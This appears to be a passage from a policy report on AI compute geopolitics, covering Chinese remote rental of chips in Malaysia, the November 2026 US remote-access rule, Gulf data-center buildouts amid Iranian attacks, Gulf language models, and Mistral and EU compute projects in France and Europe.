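Press reports in October 2026 said that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100e that year and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The original source is a study by IFP (the Institute for Progress). The South China Morning Post reported on it, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives more of the figures:

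| | 2026 | End of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used abroad | 1.0 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e |
| All compute available to China | 4.6 million H100e | 8.8 million H100e |
| Share used abroad | 22% | 32% |

IFP expected China to add 4.2 million H100e of compute, 1.8 million of it rented. The forecast came out a few weeks before the new US rule, so it is best read as an estimate of what China would have added without it.

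IFP's total for 2026 is much higher than the roughly 3 million H100e implied by ChinaTalk's April estimates, which also include about 1 million abroad. New chips could account for most of the difference, since Huawei alone was on course to make 880,000 H100e during the year. The two estimates of rented compute are almost the same despite being months apart, probably more because they are rough than because rented compute didn't grow.

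There is no reliable figure for Malaysia's share of the roughly one million H100e that China was using abroad, but Megaspeed's chips give an idea of the scale. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI assumes that the missing chips were mostly Blackwells, averaging about 2.2 H100e each. If the chips Nvidia found had the same average, they provided about 190,000 H100e, equal to almost a fifth of China's total abroad, though some of them may not have had Chinese users.

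### The US rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two new license requirements that matter for Malaysia. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

One US rule covers data centers anywhere in the world. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. A company's nationality depends on where its head office or ultimate parent is based, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS decides on applications case by case.

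Compute is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 760 H100s. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

This is very little by the standards of current AI. At a fifth of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need a little over five months to perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-V3.2, and about seven years for GPT-5. Without a license, a Chinese company could still rent enough compute to experiment or run a modest service, but not to train a competitive new flagship model. It also couldn't get around the threshold by networking small rentals at many sites, because, according to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the combined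 total of data centers that are networked to share work.

The requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data center that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips needs a license. If it already had such a customer before the rule came out, it has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get the license. BIS can stop an operator from getting new chips, though it can't switch off those already in Johor. The world's compute is doubling about every nine months, so an operator without new chips would soon have an outdated data center.

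The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show social media users and online shoppers. The exemption could cover a lot of compute, since Meta was using about half of its AI compute for such systems in mid-2025. It may also make the rule harder to enforce, because the same GPUs can rank videos or train language models.

Under the other requirement, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies whoever the final users are, unless the buyer has its head office or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without this license, while a Malaysian company needs one even to serve Malaysian hospitals. Either would need a license to rent significant compute to Alibaba.

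### Expected effects on China and Johor

If Chinese companies kept their 1 million H100e of compute abroad but couldn't add to it, IFP's forecast of China's total at the end of 2027 would fall from 8.8 million H100e to 7 million. If they lost all of their foreign compute, it would fall to 6 million. China's total would still grow either way, but the loss would hurt some developers much more than others. A company with few chips of its own can't easily replace rented ones, because Huawei's output is limited and its chips are harder to use for training.

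Developers with less compute might also release major models less often, which would lengthen their average lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three months behind when it was released. If each new Moonshot model started three months behind and the lag then grew by a month every month until the next release, the average lag would be six months with a release every six months and nine months with one release a year.

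That happens to match the lag of up to nine months that Ahmed warns Chinese models could face. But in the meantime Moonshot could publish smaller updates, and other Chinese developers might release strong models. BIS may also approve some rentals, so a complete loss of access is the worst case, not necessarily the likely one.

In Malaysia the effects began before BIS released the rule. Three days earlier, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers, according to banking executives. The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one unnamed person's guess, but it fits his account of how much capacity operators had reserved for Chinese clients.

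A property consultant in Johor was less pessimistic and told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. Projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers are likely to suffer most. They were already vulnerable because the industry faced questions about financing and returns before the rule, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). American companies may take over some of the land and power, because their exemption gives them an advantage over local and Chinese competitors. That would keep Johor's data centers busy but make Malaysia more dependent on American owners.

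### The servers missing from Malaysia's export records

When Chinese customers rent chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there, but some chips may have been sent on to China illegally. The best-known statistical evidence of this is Juniewicz's comparison of trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

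Each shipment should appear in both countries' records. A smuggler has good reason to hide a server from Malaysian customs officers, who might stop it or tell the Americans, but less reason to hide it on arrival in China, where selling these chips isn't illegal. Smuggling would therefore produce the pattern in the data, with full records in China and incomplete ones in Malaysia.

Some ordinary differences in record-keeping could produce a gap too:

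- **Freight and insurance.** Import values usually include these costs and export values don't. This might explain a difference of several percent, but not one in which the import figure is six times as high.
- **Indirect routes.** If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong who sends it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong, while China records an import from Malaysia because it normally goes by country of origin.
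- **Product codes.** An exporter may classify a partly assembled server as computer parts, and the importer may classify it as a server.
- **Free-trade zones.** Goods that only pass through one may not count as Malaysian exports.

The indirect routes are the most serious alternative. They also raise a problem for the smuggling explanation, because a server built in Taiwan and reloaded in Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese unless someone declared the wrong origin. Comparing Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore with the imports those places recorded would help distinguish between the explanations.

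Even if servers are missing from the records, they may not contain banned chips. Server statistics include machines without GPUs, and Nvidia could legally sell its H20 to China for part of the period. The data are therefore good evidence of something unusual but can't establish smuggling on their own. They are stronger evidence of smuggling when combined with the criminal cases and the seizures in Malaysia, where exporters had used false descriptions.

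If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would equal roughly 130,000–210,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's list of known cases. That is between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025. The gap is also less than two months of Taiwanese computer exports to Malaysia at the March 2025 rate, so most of the chips could have stayed in Malaysia even if smuggling was large-scale.

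### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has tightened its rules mostly in response to American pressure. In March 2025, the United States asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and then-trade minister Zafrul Aziz set up a task force with the digital minister, according to Fortune (2025). Later that year, Malaysia began requiring permits to ship US-origin AI chips out of the country.

Customs officers have since used the permit rule. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The exporter had declared them as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October. The two shipments together are worth less than 1% of the gap in the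 trade data for the previous two years.

The government told data centers to follow the new US rule. On November 24, after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment agency was due to advise operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate. American companies are its largest foreign investors, investing about 60 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 38 billion from China. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

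The permits apply to chips that leave Malaysia, so they don't help the government find out who uses the ones that stay. Johari said on November 12 that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Inspectors could count the chips in a building fairly easily, but to find out whether a Chinese company was renting them, they would need the operator's customer records and the names of the customers' ultimate owners.

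## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are paying for data centers as well as hosting them, and are buying shares in the American AI companies they want as tenants. Malaysia, by contrast, mostly provides sites for data centers that foreign companies pay for. By late 2026 the UAE and Saudi Arabia had plans for more than 11 gigawatts of capacity, but construction had only just ended on the first 200 megawatts of the largest project, less than 2% of the planned total.

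### Oil money, electricity and state companies

Both countries lack AI chips, which generally need an American export license, and developers with experience training frontier models. Their strategy is to get these in exchange for what they can offer, which is oil money, cheap natural gas, sunlight, empty land and quick government approval of projects.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's central AI company. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds data centers, and a related company, Core42, sells cloud computing. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment company MGX invests in AI abroad, including in a planned campus near Paris. According to a Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (September 2026), MGX raised $49 billion for an AI fund in July 2026, and state-backed Gulf investors are among the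 main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

The main project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it during President Trump's May 2025 visit as a 5-gigawatt campus that would start with a 1-gigawatt data center. This first phase, Stargate UAE, would cost $30 billion, and its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. OpenAI has since scaled back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites, and the Abu Dhabi first phase is reportedly no longer called Stargate.

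Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors in September 2026. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 83 megawatts. Humain still has to raise most of the financing, though it can borrow and the fund can add money.

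Electricity is the Gulf's best asset, but the planned data centers are large even by local standards. The full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. If the campus draws 5 gigawatts, that implies current demand of about 20 gigawatts. To supply the campus, the UAE would need to add the equivalent of its four-reactor Barakah nuclear plant, which took more than a decade to build. Gas plants and solar farms are faster to build, but solar power needs batteries or gas to cover the night, and burning more gas at home leaves the UAE less to export.

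The project's backers also advertise fast connections to almost half of the world's population, but this is a weaker selling point because most users would hardly notice if the servers were twice as far away. Light in optical fiber travels 3,200 kilometers and back in about 32 milliseconds, while a chatbot often takes seconds to write an answer.

### From announcements to working chips

A project can be delayed at several stages between its announcement and its first working chip. The table lists the main steps by date and gives chip counts in H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each Nvidia GB300 as about 2.5.

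| Date | Country | Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | Announced | 5 GW campus, including a 1 GW first phase |
| September 2025 | UAE | Licensed for Microsoft | about 19,000 H100e |
| November 2025 | UAE | Operating at Microsoft's sites | about 7,000 H100e |
| November 2025 | UAE | Licensed for G42 | up to about 88,000 H100e |
| November 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Licensed for Humain | up to about 88,000 H100e |
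| September 2026 | Saudi Arabia | Planned by Humain | more than 6 GW |
| September 2026 | Saudi Arabia | Planned by Amazon for 2028 | up to 50 MW |
| December 2026 | UAE | Buildings completed | 200 MW |

Microsoft reported having the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and licenses for another 60,400. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a little under a third of an H100's performance. The November licenses allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. Other companies also run AI chips in both countries, so the operating figure is a minimum. Even several times that figure would be small compared with the 818,000 H100e at New Carlisle, Indiana.

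*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts were complete. The Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026) reported only that major construction stages were complete. Finished buildings still need servers, network links and testing before they can operate. Khazna had aimed to have the 200 megawatts running in the last quarter of 2026. If the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the two buildings could hold about 240,000 H100e, nearly three times the amount in G42's 2025 license.

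Most other Gulf projects are much further from completion. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) describes the region's pipeline as almost entirely at the design stage.

### How the UAE comes second in some rankings

In 2025 the American company TRG Datacenters published a ranking of countries by AI computing power. The UAE was second to the United States, with about 23 million H100 equivalents, and Saudi Arabia was third, with about 7 million. China was listed with 0.4 million. The world's total stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million, so the UAE figure can't be the capacity of working chips.

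Epoch AI's figure for the planned later phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is reasonable for a finished campus full of 2030 chips. Colossus 2 provides about 1,200 H100e per megawatt. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers, a new site in 2030 would provide about 3,900 per megawatt. Five gigawatts would then provide 19 million H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. Adding this future capacity to that of existing clusters would overstate a country's current computing power.

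The comparison is even more misleading because Chinese companies announce few details of their plans, so planned sites add millions of H100e to the UAE's total but almost nothing to China's. When only installed chips are counted, China ranks above the UAE. It had roughly 2 million H100e in early 2026, about eight times what the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could hold.

### What the United States asked for

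The US has changed its conditions for chip exports several times. In May 2025, Reuters reported on a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with Emirati data centers would get the rest. If the chips were GB300s, G42's share would have been 250,000 H100e a year. Six months later, the US government granted G42 its first license, which covered about a third of that amount and came with security and reporting requirements.

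The UAE made two larger promises, to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

In July 2026 the US government relaxed its export controls on the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the country out of two groups that face extra restrictions and into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. Freifeld (2026) explains in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and American companies in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI, can now receive advanced AI chips without a license for each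 purchase.

The UAE was the first Arab country in Country Group A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026), but Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4, which covers countries of concern for missile technology. The American rule of November 2026 that limited renting compute to Chinese companies also restored the license requirement for advanced chips going to D:4 countries, according to Morrison Foerster. Humain therefore still needs US approval to get these chips.

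Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that G42 and Core42's approvals to buy chips expire automatically on April 6, 2027, unless the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security acts. Nine months is very short for a campus that will take years to build, so G42 has a strong reason to follow the rules and order chips early.

The limits on Chinese companies apply in the UAE as they do in Malaysia. According to Mondaq's summary of guidance from May 2026, the UAE is among the places where companies with a Chinese parent still need a license for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security may also downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion, which matters more to the UAE now that it has a good status.

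The UAE still decides where the data centers are built, supplies their electricity and makes the laws that apply there. G42 can choose what to do with the chips it owns, within the limits on Chinese customers. Chips already delivered would keep working if Washington stopped supplying more. But most of the chips under the 2025 agreement were for American companies, which decide which models run on them and who can use them. If the final shares are similar, the UAE could rise a long way in a ranking of countries by chips hosted, but much less in a ranking by chips owned.

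### Arguments over the exports

Supporters of the exports say the Gulf will build AI data centers anyway and will turn to Huawei if it can't buy American chips. This argument is weak for the next few years because Huawei doesn't have enough chips to sell. A 1-gigawatt site as efficient as Colossus 2 needs 1.2 million H100e, more than Huawei's entire 2026 output, and Chinese buyers want those chips too. The argument could become stronger around 2030 if China solves its memory shortage.

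The financial case is better, because American cloud companies and AI developers need outside money to keep expanding at their present pace. Gulf funds can invest very large sums and are less likely than private investors to withdraw after a bad quarter. Their money also gives the Gulf some influence, because a dispute over chips could now deprive American developers of a source of capital.

The US government gave mostly diplomatic reasons for the July rule. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they included the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its commitment to effective export controls, and close commercial ties. Only the commitment to export controls bears directly on whether the chips would be safe from diversion.

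Critics worry most that China will benefit. Smugglers would find it hard to remove thousands of servers unnoticed from a famous campus where American companies work. Remote use by Chinese-owned companies is a more realistic danger, because to detect it inspectors would have to trace who owns the customers, as in Malaysia.

Another objection is that sending chips to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for American sites. This is at least partly true as long as TSMC and memory makers can't meet demand. How much it matters depends on whether the American sites would have power in time to use the chips. A chip that runs in Abu Dhabi this year may be worth more to OpenAI than one that waits a year for a grid connection in Ohio.

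The July rule promised that officials would "favorably review" license applications involving MGX. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from a company with links to the Trump family to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The connection makes it harder to believe that officials judged MGX only on security, though it doesn't prove that they made the promise in return for the investment.

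### The war with Iran

Critics' most concrete argument comes from the war with Iran. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported (September 2026) that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had declared sites linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, legitimate targets. In July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them.

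Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, half a year after the first attacks. Cloud companies divide a region among separate sites so that customers can keep working if one fails. This protects well against a fire or a power failure, but an enemy can hit several sites in one night.

The Abu Dhabi campus is an obvious target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the campus's location, which had not been public, and the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

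The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials are revising the plan. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, while the other 4 gigawatts would probably go to several sites around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer campus. Officials are considering underground halls, missile interceptors, electronic jamming and backup power, and may put military data inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Reuters couldn't determine how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost.

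Dispersing the project would limit the damage from a single attack, but it would also make the project less useful for training. Developers can serve users from ten 400-megawatt sites almost as well as from one 4-gigawatt site, but training a model across all ten would be much harder. The project would also look much less like the giant American sites it was supposed to rival.

The war also threatens deliveries, because ships reach Abu Dhabi's main ports through the Strait of Hormuz, along Iran's coast. AI servers are valuable enough for their weight to ship by air. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs several million dollars and weighs less than two tons. Transformers, generators and cooling units are much heavier for their price and normally come by sea. Builders in the UAE can unload them at Fujairah, on the other side of the strait, and truck them the rest of the way. Saudi Arabia can use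 its ports on the Red Sea.

Insurance is another cost. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or accept the risk. If war cover cost 1% of a site's value a year, insuring the $30 billion first phase would cost $300 million annually. A state owner could absorb that or act as its own insurer, but a private company without government backing would find the same site much less attractive.

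So far the war has made investors more careful but has not driven them all away. Khazna says it has seen no slowdown in demand, and a speaker quoted in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) said that major companies "aren't going to walk away", though both have reasons to sound confident. Amazon's announcement of new capacity in Saudi Arabia is stronger evidence, because it came after Iran had hit the company's data centers elsewhere in the Gulf. But the new capacity is 50 megawatts, less than 1% of what Humain plans. An adviser to data-center operators told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while foreign investors were divided between pressing ahead and waiting.

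Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build the halls and supply the electricity, but that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the projects could become expensive real estate without servers. Signed contracts for the later phases would therefore do much more to ease doubts about the campus than the buildings of December 2026.

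### Falcon, Jais, K2 Think and ALLaM

Both countries develop models as well, and the UAE started early. None of them was among the 200 leading models from seven countries that Microsoft counted in 2025. Their makers have relied on foreign models to different degrees:

| Model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) and Falcon-H1 (2025) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | None, trained from scratch |
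| Jais (2023) | A G42 company, MBZUAI and the US chipmaker Cerebras | None at first; Meta's Llama 2 for some later versions |
| K2 Think (2025) | MBZUAI and G42 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2 Think V2 (2026) | MBZUAI | The university's own K2-V2 |
| ALLaM (2024) | The Saudi data and AI authority; now Humain | Llama 2 for most of the first versions |

MBZUAI is an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Its K2 Think model drew attention in September 2025 because its developers said it could match much larger models at mathematics with only 32 billion parameters. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, tested it and found that about half the problems in one of the mathematics tests had probably been in its training data. They also found that the developers had compared the best of several K2 Think answers with single answers from other models. Under equal conditions, K2 Think was no better than other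 open-weight models of about its size.

The choice of base was also awkward because, a few months earlier, the UAE had promised to cut AI ties with China. Alibaba couldn't take back a model that anyone can download, but it could keep the next version closed. Version 2 of the university's model removed this dependence on Alibaba by using a different base, K2-V2. It is an achievement for a university, but it is not a frontier model. In December 2025, K2-V2 scored less than two-thirds as high as the leading model on Artificial Analysis' index.

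Jais and ALLaM were built for the narrower purpose of working well in Arabic. Less than 1% of the text on the public web is in Arabic, and much of that is in the formal written language rather than the dialects people speak. A developer who collects more dialect and local material can therefore beat a general model of the same size in Arabic. It is less clear whether such a developer can beat the much larger American models, which are also trained on Arabic text, because good general ability often makes up for a smaller share of Arabic in the training data.

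Falcon gives the best idea of how Emirati training has grown. Training a standard model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations
- Falcon-H1, largest version: 6 × 34 billion × 18 trillion = 3.7 × 10²⁴

The institute used about the same amount of computation in 2025 as in 2023, but got a much better and cheaper model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, also from 2025, took 18 times as much computation.

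A shortage of chips will soon do little to explain that difference. At a fifth of their rated 8-bit speed, the 88,000 H100e in G42's first license could repeat the training of Falcon 180B in about 30 hours. In about three weeks, they could perform as many operations as GPT-5's training needed. A frontier developer also needs compute for experiments before such a run, and people who know which experiments to try. G42 would have to take chips away from paying customers for both the experiments and the training run, with no assurance that the resulting model would be better than one it could download for free.

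## France and the European Union

France has an established AI developer (Mistral), surplus nuclear electricity and some of the same Emirati funding as the campus in Abu Dhabi. Its largest planned AI data center, at Fouju near Paris, will not open before 2028. Mistral now operates one data center of its own, with roughly 4% as much compute as Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The European Union wants to support up to seven large sites, which it calls gigafactories, but they would do little to raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute, which is about 5%.

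### Mistral's money and models

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It offers open-weight and closed models and a chatbot called Le Chat. Orrick (2026), its law firm, lists five rounds of investment:

- June 2023: €105 million
- December 2023: €385 million
- June 2024: €600 million
- September 2025: €1.7 billion
- September 2026: €3 billion

The total, about €5.8 billion ($6.7 billion), is a record for a European AI developer. By comparison, Anthropic was on course to spend $6 billion on compute in a single quarter of 2026.

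Mistral's owners come from several countries. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, led the 2025 funding round. It became the top shareholder and got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025). Samsung led the €3 billion round in 2026, which valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. One of the co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, as The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* explains. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists the American firms BlackRock and Andreessen Horowitz, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors. Nvidia and Microsoft own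 shares too. The 2026 investors together bought at most 14% of the company, so none of them gained control through that round.

Mistral's models are good but not among the very best. Microsoft's 2025 ranking of countries put France's lag between China's, which was under six months, and Israel's, which was 11 months. According to Raschka's figures for December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, so Mistral's weaker open models were at least 93 days behind. The AI Index counted only one notable model from France for 2025.

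A shortage of chips handicapped Mistral. It used 3,000 Nvidia H200s to train Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter open-weight model released in December 2025. Running at a fifth of their rated speed, those chips would need about 21 months to perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-5.

### Mistral becomes a data-center owner

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed €722 million ($830 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for its own data center (Laurent 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip, which suggests the chips are from Nvidia's latest generation. If they are GB300s, they have the computing power of about 34,500 H100s and could match the computation used to train GPT-5 in about eight weeks of doing nothing else. A frontier developer would need many more chips to run experiments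 and serve users.

Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centers in France and elsewhere in Europe. One is running outside Paris and another is under construction in Sweden, according to *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026). In the long term, Mensch plans for Mistral to rely entirely on capacity it builds itself.

Some of that capacity will serve other companies. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to use part of Mistral's European GPU infrastructure under a contract worth several billion dollars. An American company will therefore rent chips from a French owner, whereas in most of the countries covered so far local or Chinese developers rent them from American owners. The chips Microsoft will rent are still American.

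In August, five large European customers, including ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus and the shipping company CMA CGM, bought multi-year units of compute from a planned 1-gigawatt expansion that Mistral has not yet built (Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). The expansion would have more than 20 times the power of a site with 34,500 H100e. Advance sales make it easier to borrow for construction, since lenders can see where the income will come from. They also commit chips to customers that Mistral might otherwise use for training, so the company could become a large cloud provider without getting much closer to the frontier.

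### The Paris summit's projects in late 2026

President Macron promoted France as a place to build AI infrastructure at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to a question submitted in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the promised investment totals €109 billion, including €50 billion through MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investor. Almost two years later, very little of the planned compute is running.

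| Project | Original plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's site near Paris | Mistral's first data center | Operating |
| Fouju campus | 1.4 GW, construction from 2026, opening in 2028 | Early construction work, first buildings due in early 2028 |
| Fluidstack site | 1 GW, with a €10 billion first phase opening in 2026 | At most a small part can be running |

The Fouju campus, the most important of these projects, belongs to Campus IA, a company backed by MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. It is a good example of how many approvals a French site needs. According to Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local association of municipalities, the developers signed a grid-connection agreement in January 2026. Environmental permits followed in July and a building permit on August 28, after three consultations and a formal public inquiry.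 The timeline gives September as the start of construction, but archaeologists are to keep digging on 15 hectares until the end of the year, and one of the timeline's headings dates the first phase's construction to 2027–2028. Heavy building work has therefore probably not begun on much of the site.

The first three data centers should open in early 2028. The regional environment authority estimates that the 11 planned buildings will consume around 850 megawatts, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. If the buildings are about the same size, the first three would use around 230 megawatts. Mistral has reserved up to 200 megawatts on the campus, so it could take most of that.

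The larger figure of 1.4 gigawatts is the final capacity of the grid connection. The connection will start at 700 megawatts, according to the industry site World Construction Network. Grid connections are usually larger than expected consumption to allow for peaks and later growth, so 850 megawatts better indicates how much power the planned buildings would use.

Opponents had filed six legal challenges by October 23 (Blot, in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*), and these could still delay the campus. Fouju has 650 residents and an annual budget of €650,000, and its mayor expects the data center to bring in millions of euros a year. The environmental group FNE 77 objects to pollution from 613 backup generators and to the possible release of long-lasting chemicals from 680 cooling units. In June, environmental groups also asked the Tribunal administratif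 de Grenoble to suspend the permit for a smaller computing center that the French company Sesterce plans in Alixan, in southeastern France.

Much less is certain about the 1-gigawatt site that Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Britain, agreed to build in France at the time of the summit. If finished, it would rival New Carlisle. Whatever Fluidstack has built in France is much smaller than promised.

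### What nuclear power solves

France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, which run day and night and emit very little carbon dioxide. In 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, an average of about 10 gigawatts. A data center drawing 1.4 gigawatts all year would use 12 terawatt-hours, or about a seventh of that surplus. France could supply Fouju from existing plants, without the large amount of new generation that the UAE would have to build for its planned campus.

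Neighboring countries already use the electricity France exports. If France keeps more of it for data centers, Germany or Italy has to replace it, so the surplus adds less to Europe's capacity for AI than to France's. The surplus is also a yearly average. On cold winter evenings, when millions of French homes with electric heating need power at once, France may have little left to export.

Data centers in France have to wait for high-voltage lines and substations, and the country's reactors don't shorten that wait. RTE, the French grid operator, has created a faster connection procedure for large consumers, which the Fouju project is the first to use (RTE, 2026). The procedure covers only a small number of sites where conditions are already favorable. *Rapport Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages* (2026), from a government working group on electrification, proposes,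 among other measures, more fast-track sites, zones where the grid is ready before a developer arrives, and easier approval of data centers in the Paris region. These proposals suggest that a shortage of electricity is not the main obstacle.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU has two programs with similar names. AI factories are public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and small companies use them. There are 19 in 16 countries, and they cost €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers jointly through EuroHPC JU. Its JUPITER system in Germany is among the ten fastest on the Top500 list, and France's Alice Recoque should follow in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)). A high position on that list means less for AI,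 as the example of Fugaku showed.

Gigafactories would be bigger and mostly private. Companies would build and run them, and public bodies would promise to buy some of the computing time. The table's minimum sizes come from EuroHPC JU's provisional plans of June 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the same full sizes for the official July call.

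| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in first phase | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum full size | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money per site, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | February 4, 2027 | December 3, 2026 |

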